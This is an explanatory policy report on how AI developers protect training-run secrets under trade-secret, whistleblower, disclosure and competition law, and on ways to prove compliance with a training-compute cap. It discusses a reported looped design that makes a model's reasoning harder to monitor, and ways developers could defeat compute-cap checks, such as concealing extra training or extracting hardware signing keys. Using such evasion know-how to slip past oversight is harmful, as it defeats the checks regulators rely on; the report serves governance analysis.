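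Apart from that possibility, a developer that lost only technical discussions would probably have no clear duty to tell a government. It may still want to call the police early. The FBI can obtain records from internet companies and question people whom the developer has no power to question. OpenAI called the FBI after finding the recorder in its conference room in 2026. It did not call the FBI about the 2023 hack, so the FBI had no chance to check the executives' belief that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

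### What trade-secret law protects

The two main American laws that apply to stolen training-run information are the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner sue, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which lets the government prosecute.

1. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
2. The information has economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.
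3. The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, for instance through theft, bribery, spying or a broken promise of secrecy. Receiving it from someone else is enough if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that it came out in one of those ways.
4. The secret relates to a product or service sold, or meant for sale, across state or national borders.

These elements suit training-run information better than most security rules do, because they apply equally to weights and know-how. A data mix can qualify as a trade secret, and so can a record of what failed. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, gives the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. So the recipe firm's discovery that one tiramisu recipe ruined the first run could be a trade secret, as long as the firm tried to protect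 it.

Owners often have trouble showing that they took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The law doesn't demand perfect security, but confidentiality agreements, labels and access limits help show that the owner tried to protect it. Marking a file confidential is weak evidence if anyone with the link can open it. The owner also has to describe the secret in the lawsuit, which could expose it, so judges usually restrict who may read the description. California's statute requires the description before the two sides begin exchanging evidence, but a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the 2016 Act does not.

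### Three rivals with the same method

Suppose three competitors of the recipe firm all start dropping recipes longer than 700 words. One has hired the engineer who chose the limit. Another read about it on the food blog. The third ran its own tests and arrived at the same number.

The competitor that hired the engineer faces the most legal risk, but hiring her isn't illegal in itself. The firm that suspects a leak would need evidence that she disclosed or used its secret in her new job. To hold the competitor responsible, it would also need evidence linking the competitor to what she did, such as messages in which a manager asks for her former employer's settings. In a case about self-driving cars, Waymo sued Uber in 2017 after Uber bought a start-up founded by a former Waymo engineer. Waymo alleged that he had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled during the trial for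 shares worth about $245 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its products. The engineer later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and then received a presidential pardon.

xAI's lawsuits show how much harder it is to reach the new employer when that link is missing. xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order did not decide whether he had broken the law.

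xAI then sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, alleging that it had hired away several employees to get at xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. She found that xAI had not alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there. She allowed xAI to file an amended complaint, so the ruling did not by itself end the case. It does show that a court won't infer an employer's guilt merely from suspicious behaviour by the people it hires.

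The competitor that read the blog is much safer, because a fact that is generally known no longer qualifies as a secret. That applies even though the competitor may have had reason to suspect that the blogger's source broke a promise, as a lawyer for the recipe firm would argue. In 2004, a California appeals court held that an injunction against a man who had republished code for unlocking DVDs was no longer justified, partly because so many people already had the code. A competitor could still be liable if it got the method privately from the blogger before publication, or if it used the news as a reason to go after details the blog left out. The source who broke the promise remains liable even after everyone else is free to use the information.

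The competitor that did its own tests has done nothing wrong, because the Act says that independent derivation and reverse engineering are not improper means. Its main problem may be proving that it did the work independently, if it also employs someone who used to work at the recipe firm. Courts accept indirect evidence, such as access to the secret followed by a product that closely resembles it. Dated test results are the best protection against a false accusation. OpenAI has not publicly accused Z.ai of copying Astra's looped design. A suit against a foreign company under the 2016 Act would require an act in the United States that furthered the theft.

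If the recipe firm wins, the court can order the rival to stop using the method and to pay for what it gained. In the earlier example, the rival saved $34,000 by learning the firm's three working ideas. A court might treat that saving as unjust gain, though appeals courts disagree about when avoided research costs can count. If the theft was deliberate and malicious, the court can add up to twice the award, for a total of up to $34,000 + 2 × $34,000 = $102,000. Money is a poor remedy when a rival has used a stolen method to train its next model, and a court order to stop using the method may come after the model is on sale.

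### Staff who leave, and California's ban on non-competes

California has treated agreements not to compete as void since the nineteenth century, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, employers may not try to enforce one against a worker in the state even if the worker signed it elsewhere. The state's courts also won't let an employer block a departing engineer's new job on the ground that she will inevitably use what she knows. The 2016 Act similarly allows a court to put conditions on someone's new work if there is evidence of a threatened theft, but not merely because of what the person knows.

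California companies therefore rely on confidentiality agreements, which are enforceable if they don't amount to a ban on working in the field. These agreements work fairly well for copied files, but they do little about a researcher who remembers which of her old employer's large experiments failed and quietly steers her new team away from repeating them. She may be breaking her agreement, but her old employer would have trouble finding out.

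### Criminal prosecution

The Economic Espionage Act defines two crimes. Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would hurt the owner. It carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls, and carries up to 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the foreign government received anything, and an attempt is also a crime.

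In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of theft in 2024 and added the espionage charges a year later. Their evidence included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the city of Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China build computing infrastructure to match the best in the world. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury evidently disagreed, but a company that relies on this verdict to leave its files open to all employees would be taking a risk, since another jury could decide that such access was unreasonable.

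Ding's case was comparatively easy to prove because he uploaded files. In the OpenAI recorder case, prosecutors charged illegal interception, which they can prove without showing that the recordings contained a trade secret. When someone passes on knowledge only in conversation, prosecutors may have no file to show a jury and no charge they can bring without proving a trade secret.

### When staff may disclose a secret

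In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That summer Senator Schatz's office wrote to OpenAI, asking it to describe its policies against retaliation and to say who oversaw its reporting channels.

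SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law in California. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report every month what they have done about it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

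These protections would be hard to apply to the leak about Astra. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists, METR or Redwood. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Using recurrent depth is not in itself illegal. If Wang, Korbak or Balesni raised concerns about the design with a manager who could investigate, SB 53 might protect that conversation, but it would not protect the messages to Greenblatt that OpenAI suspected.

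European law allows somewhat more. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect someone who goes to the press when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The person must still suspect a breach of the law. In both places, an employee who thinks a lawful design is dangerous needs the employer's permission to get an outside expert's opinion before going to the authorities.

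## Telling regulators, testers and rivals what they need to know

A developer that hides a design from its rivals may still have to describe it to a regulator, and may want outsiders to test it. Each of these recipients needs something different. Suppose the recipe firm's app sometimes drops the word "nuts" from a list of ingredients. A food-safety inspector needs to know how the firm checks for this, an outside tester needs to run the app on a few thousand recipes, and cooks need to know the error rate. A rival whose app has the same fault would like to know the cause, but none of them needs the firm's 40,000 pairs of recipes.

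The table lists the main disclosure duties in the European Union and California.

| Duty | Recipient | What it covers about the training run | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office or national authorities | Architecture, parameters, design choices, data, training compute and time | On request |
| EU compute notice | European Commission | That the run has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing |
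| EU model report (voluntary code) | AI Office | General account of architecture, training method and data, plus risk tests | By launch, with a short extension in some cases |
| EU training-content summary | Public | Types and amounts of data, main public datasets, most-used websites | By launch |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | No training details; uses, restrictions and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | By launch |
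| SB 53 internal-use summary (large developers) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally | Usually every three months |

### Regulators

The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

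The technical documentation would be the most useful item to a rival, because it includes the main design choices and the reasons for them. The Act doesn't specifically require run logs or failed experiments, but explaining a choice may mean describing the alternative that failed. A developer hands over the documentation only if a national authority or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) asks for it, so until then there is no government copy to steal.

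The compute notice reveals little about scale, because its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is less than half of what the leaked figures imply for GPT-4. The timing is more sensitive, since a developer may have to notify the Commission months before launch. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers capable of large-scale harm, while protecting trade secrets.

Compute is also an imperfect sign of which models deserve attention. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws were based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to reasoning models. The EU threshold counts compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but not compute used to run the finished model for users.

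Article 78 of the Act requires officials and the experts they hire to keep developers' trade secrets confidential, ask only for information they strictly need to assess a risk, secure it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. Hackers may still break into a regulator's systems. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid vaccine. Some of the stolen material later appeared online, partly altered. An AI developer's model report could reach a competitor in the same way, or through an official who takes a job in the industry.

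California's SB 53 requires less information, so there is less to steal. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, or to reports of safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may, however, pass the incident reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies.

### When a new design makes a model harder to monitor

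Astra's reported looped design raises the question of whether a developer must disclose an architecture change that affects monitoring. In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office. Its model report has to describe the architecture and how it differs from the developer's earlier models. The report must also cover changes that affect how well safety measures work, and the Code gives the example of a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report such changes.

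OpenAI signed the Code, so its report on Astra should have covered both the design and the drop in monitorability, but the public can't check because the report is confidential. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so the AI Office would have to request such details from it. Signatories' reports are due around launch, when changing the design would be expensive.

California has no equivalent duty. A transparency report under SB 53 doesn't have to mention architecture, and a harder-to-read chain of thought is not by itself a safety incident. A large developer could still have an indirect duty, because SB 53 requires it to follow its own published safety framework. If it promises there to test whether people can monitor a new model, it has to run the test and can't make a materially false statement about the result.

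### Outside testers

Testers can see more than regulators routinely do. A firm that measures a model's hacking ability only needs to use the model, but a firm that judges whether people can monitor the model may need its chains of thought and some knowledge of its architecture. Developers usually protect themselves with a contract that lets them remove confidential material before the tester publishes.

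Anthropic used that right on METR's assessment of its research. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's pretraining loss figures, though he said he had no private information (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If he was right, METR knew those figures before Anthropic published them in December 2026.

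A tester that works for several developers can reveal one developer's secret to another without formally breaking its promise of confidentiality. Suppose a tester examines a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, and then asks another company for the first time how many passes its model makes. That company could guess from the question what the tester had seen. The tester can avoid this by giving every client the same questionnaire, provided it covers designs that nobody is yet known to use.

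Government testers face stricter penalties than private ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime. A private tester usually risks only a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. There may soon be more private testers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

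### The public

Rivals can read whatever a developer publishes, so the laws allow developers to leave things out. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Since the law does not require developers to disclose the architecture, data or compute, they will mostly redact their risk assessments and safety frameworks.

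The European summary of training content goes further, but only for data. Developers list the websites that supplied most of their scraped text. They may leave private suppliers unnamed, as OpenAI did for Astra. The model report stays confidential, although signers of the Code publish a shortened version when needed to assess or reduce risk.

Another California law, AB 2013, may expose more. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the sources and whether the developers cleaned or modified the data. The law has no explicit exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal its trade secrets. The risk depends on whether the summary has to include details such as filter settings.

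### Rivals and competition law

Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other about their plans. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Exchanging information can break either rule if it makes rivals compete less, and future plans are riskier to exchange than old results. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to breach Article 101.

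Suppose the recipe firm and a rival both plan to launch a new app in March. If each learns that the other could wait until September, both can wait without losing customers. Cooks would use the old apps for six more months, but both firms would have that time to fix the missing nuts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint restraint can depend on this kind of early information, and competition authorities worry about rivals learning it.

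A safety motive doesn't automatically make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful in a particular trade. An agreement to share test methods is easier to defend, because the companies can still compete on everything else.

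The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tries to keep to that kind of sharing. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect attempts to distil their models. The announced categories don't include architectures, data mixes, training budgets or launch dates. But a company that warns others about an unreleased model's hacking ability still reveals that the model exists.

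In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. He thought some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

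On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the discussions might be illegal, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. Whatever the court decides, the case could discourage other companies from asking for legal advice in public.

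Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks differently. The Defense Production Act might also help. It allows the US government to set up voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Officials would first have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, and they would supervise the meetings.

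The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker arrangement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Signing the accord doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.

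Since 2004, companies in Europe have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify its harm to competition. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance doesn't bind the courts.

### Publishing measurements to slow the race

Publishing a measurement informs rivals without a private meeting. Employees had asked for better tools of this kind before their companies acted. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a group of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Amodei. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, among others (Nolan, 2026).

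On 22 November Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

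Competitors can conclude from OpenAI's graph that its pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026. They may look harder for the cause, but the graph doesn't reveal it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training. Part of the acceleration may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring the loss produced the shape of the graph, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test text.

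Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, calling this "responding in kind". The outlet 机器之心 writes that leading laboratories had long treated such curves as among their most sensitive research information. One company's disclosure had apparently prompted another's within twelve days, without any agreement to exchange them.

The two curves are hard to compare. Both companies measure how much probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next:

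loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

where p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. The result depends on how the developer cuts up the text. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well and the logarithms add up to −700 for both. If one company cuts the document into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70. If the other cuts it into 1,300, its loss is 0.54, although its model is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit.

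Comparing companies' published losses directly can be misleading. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Anthropic gives a much lower loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model is from 2024 and isn't ahead of OpenAI's next generation. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would solve part of the problem. The companies would also need to use the same test text, but OpenAI used its own code, which it won't want to give Anthropic. A neutral tester could keep a secret text and measure everyone's models on it.

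A limit on pretraining loss would also leave reinforcement learning uncapped. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that developers would then rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Publication does not remove the legal risk either. The September lawsuit treats public statements as the offer and acceptance of an agreement, and a proposal for common limits could be read the same way. Kaplan describes limits that each company would adopt individually. These would be easier to defend in court, as long as each company would follow its own limits even if the others didn't.

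### Proving compliance with a compute cap

Developers would trust a limit more if they could check that others were keeping to it. Suppose several developers accept a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP per training run. One of them trains a model for 95 days on 25,000 A100 chips, the cluster described in the GPT-4 leak, and uses 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That developer wants to prove that it kept to the cap without revealing its parameters, tokens or method.

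The cloud host's bill is the simplest evidence. At full speed, the cluster could have done

25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

so the bill alone doesn't prove compliance. It would do so for a developer that used no more than about 11,700 of these chips for the same period, because they could not exceed the cap even at full speed. This method is available now and reveals nothing about the recipe, but it requires developers to use far fewer chips than the cap really allows.

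An auditor can measure more precisely by reading the company's records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies this to a different cap, on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Under this cap, the company logs the chips, model and data used in every job, and the public sees only percentages that an auditor has verified. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of extremely fast AI self-improvement by a year.

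Such a cap needs a definition of work on capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to fall outside it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Auditing is possible today, but it creates a single collection of records that the auditor can read and that would be extremely valuable to a rival. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version isn't robust enough against companies that try to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

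Another method is to rerun random pieces of the training.

1. During the run, the developer saves regular checkpoints and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each. Nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint from its fingerprint, but any later change to the checkpoint would produce a different one.
2. After the run, a checker chooses some intervals at random.
3. A computer in a sealed facility repeats the training in those intervals, using the developer's data and code.
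4. If the results match the fingerprints, the checker learns only that the intervals were genuine.

With 10,000 intervals of about 14 minutes each, repeating 20 of them takes only 0.2 percent of the original compute. If the developer falsified a tenth of the intervals to hide extra training, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

A developer could instead hide all the extra training in one interval. The weights would then change by an unusually large amount between two checkpoints, so the checker should also repeat the intervals with the largest changes. Storage would be expensive, since 10,000 copies of the weights would take up 36,000 terabytes at GPT-4's reported size. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a version of this method for AI agreements. Researchers have tested related methods on small models and found ways to fool some of those methods.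 The method works best if repeated runs give identical results, which Microsoft AI says its system achieves.

Secure hardware could do the counting. Nvidia's H100 and later chips, though not the A100, can run a program in protected memory and sign a statement about which program ran. In the example, an approved program would count operations across the cluster, and the signed result would show only that the total was below 3 × 10^25. Cloud companies already sell this protection, but nobody has publicly used it to prove the compute of a frontier training run. The developer usually controls the building that houses the chips, which makes cheating easier. In October 2025, researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign such statements. The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection.

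A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could quickly prove that 6 × N × D is below the cap while keeping N and D secret. But this would prove only that the arithmetic was right, and the developer could have entered false numbers. Proving how the model was trained is far harder. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. GPT-4 reportedly used 28,000 times as many parameters for every token.

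| Method | What the checker learns | What the checker must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host's bill | Number of chips and time | The host | Usable now, but crude |
| Auditor reads the records | Potentially the whole recipe | The company's records | Usable now; weak against determined cheating |
| Rerunning random pieces | Whether the pieces match | The sealed facility | Tested on small models |
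| Secure hardware | Whether the total is below the cap | The chip maker, and that nobody tampered with the server | On sale, but unproven for this use |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the training | Whether the total is below the cap | The mathematics and the software | Far too slow for leading models |

The methods could be combined. For example, secure hardware could sign the operation count, and a quick zero-knowledge proof could then show that the signed count is below the cap. None of the methods detects training on chips the checker doesn't know about, so enforcing a cap also requires a reliable count of the chips each company can use.

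Even a perfect proof reveals one fact, that the total was below the cap. If rivals could keep asking about new caps, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers would narrow any range of possible totals to about a thousandth of its width. The companies should therefore agree on a few thresholds before training begins and refuse questions about any others.

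## Comparing the rules proposed to protect training-run secrecy

A government that wants developers to prove a few facts about their training runs must also decide how much to help them keep the rest secret. Existing security rules mostly protect model weights, and trade-secret law mostly helps after a theft. Since 2024, politicians, researchers and a former OpenAI employee have proposed further protections for training-run information, ranging from voluntary guidance to prison for people who leak it.

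Four questions help in comparing the proposals.

1. Which information does the rule cover, and which routes out of the company?
2. Who enforces it?
3. How much does it slow research or weaken competition?
4. Can staff, testers and regulators still learn about a dangerous design?

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner published an early argument for such rules in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that developers had to protect algorithmic secrets years before they needed equally strong protection for weights. He thought that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China, and that developers were already working out the methods for far more capable AI. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period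 ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that such a theft took place, though a successful one might leave no public trace.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods make training about 10^0.5, or 3.2, times more efficient every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar rate, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a country keeps all its new methods secret for t years and its rivals find none of them, its advantage is

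advantage = 10^(0.5 × t).

Keeping training secrets for two years would be equivalent to having ten times as much compute, which matches Aschenbrenner's figure for the value of the secrets. Six months of secrecy would be equivalent to only 1.8 times as much. Two years may be optimistic, since several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

He thought companies could protect the secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet and monitor those people and separate them from other staff. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an hour's conversation could give them away. But many trading firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, and California doesn't enforce such agreements.

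Aschenbrenner wrote that companies facing a determined state would need government help, including security clearances, secure rooms and the threat of prison for leaking. He answered the objection that security would slow research by arguing that the United States would still have a lead if its research ran at 90 percent of its speed, but not if China stole that research instantly.

That comparison uses the two extremes. Let k be the share of a year's progress that a rival gains without the controls, and f the share it gains with them. The lead after a year is

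without controls: 1 − k
with controls: 0.9 − f

so the controls lengthen the lead only if k − f is more than 0.1. If the rival would gain everything without them and half with them, the lead grows from nothing to 0.4 years, or about five months. If most methods soon become public anyway, the figures might be 90 and 85 percent, and the controls would halve the lead from 0.1 to 0.05 years. A strict rule therefore makes sense only for information that a rival would otherwise steal and couldn't soon find out in another way.

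### Security standards that name methods

Two bills from 2025 would extend official security advice beyond model weights. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which Representative Darin LaHood introduced in June, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a playbook for protecting advanced AI. Under the House text, the agency would identify any information that would "meaningfully contribute" to a thief's progress, including "core insights" about how to develop such systems. This could cover a record of failed experiments as well as a successful method, because the test is how useful the information would be to a thief.

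Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed a similar bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. The Senate text defines technology theft to include stealing architectures and "core algorithmic insights", but doesn't mention run logs or failed experiments. The NSA would recommend ways to vet staff, control access and counter spies, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agency would also publish an unclassified version for industry.

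Neither bill would require developers to follow the advice, so the bills would cost little but might also have little effect. The House bill had not become law by January 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A later bill has stronger enforcement but covers less. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. But the framework's cybersecurity section has to cover only "nonpublic model weights", so a company could pass the audit while leaving every run log open to all its staff. Cybersecurity Dive describes another House AI bill that would have Congress's auditors examine how developers protect weights. Replacing "model weights" in the FRONTIER Act with the earlier House bill's test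 would let auditors check the protection of methods too.

Congress has gone further for companies that sell AI to the military. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The section covers the methods and data used to develop a system as well as its weights.

Industry could also write the standards itself. In a talk called *Security*, one of the SL5 Task Force's leaders describes it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It wants American developers to be able to adopt the highest security level within three years. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could adopt RAND's levels for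 protecting methods more quickly than Congress could pass a law. However, the largest companies would probably write its rules, and could choose requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

### Counterintelligence help and staff vetting

A government can sometimes tell a company things that the company's security team could not discover, such as which foreign intelligence service is approaching its engineers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) asked defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence officials to work with developers against hackers and insider threats. This is broad enough to cover training-run information, but developers can decline the help.

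The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is less specific. It makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its detailed instructions concern cyber defence, testing models before release, and crimes committed with AI. The section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritise laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, but doesn't name the Economic Espionage Act, the main criminal law against stealing trade secrets.

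The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November. In *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Bonk (2026) reports that its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Such a unit could help with cases like the recording device at OpenAI, where the FBI made an arrest nine days after the company found it. In *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, Goswami (2026) sees the FBI's speed and publicity as a sign of how much the government and the developers have at stake.

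Companies are also hiring people with this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers can bring experience of catching spies, but not the government's legal power to obtain records or its access to classified warnings.

Vetting staff is harder to do fairly. Ordinary US security clearances are open only to citizens, so requiring them for work on secret methods would exclude many researchers. According to the research group MacroPolo, about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become US citizens, but a clearance rule would still remove many people who know the secrets, some of whom might take that knowledge to a rival abroad. Checking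 for false credentials and undisclosed foreign ties would exclude far fewer people and could apply to everyone equally.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers a more drastic solution, a secure national project. It argues that China and other powers have probably already penetrated the leading laboratories. The public evidence is too thin to confirm this. The report also warns that a project using existing supply chains could put Chinese-made parts with hidden flaws inside its data centres. Moving researchers into a government building would therefore not be enough to protect their methods.

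### A duty to report theft

OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the hacker who read its internal forum in 2023. If two other developers had suffered similar thefts that year and also kept quiet, nobody could have noticed the pattern. A duty to report would let one agency compare cases and warn other companies.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a 2026 bill, would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department. Moran thinks a separate bill on reporting could pass more quickly and win bipartisan support, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

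Obernolte's bill defines an incident clearly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to weights, don't require anyone to have been hurt. This improves on California's SB 53, which doesn't count such access until someone has been hurt. But OpenAI would still not have had to report the 2023 theft, because the hacker never reached the weights.

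The Trump administration is planning a broader system. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

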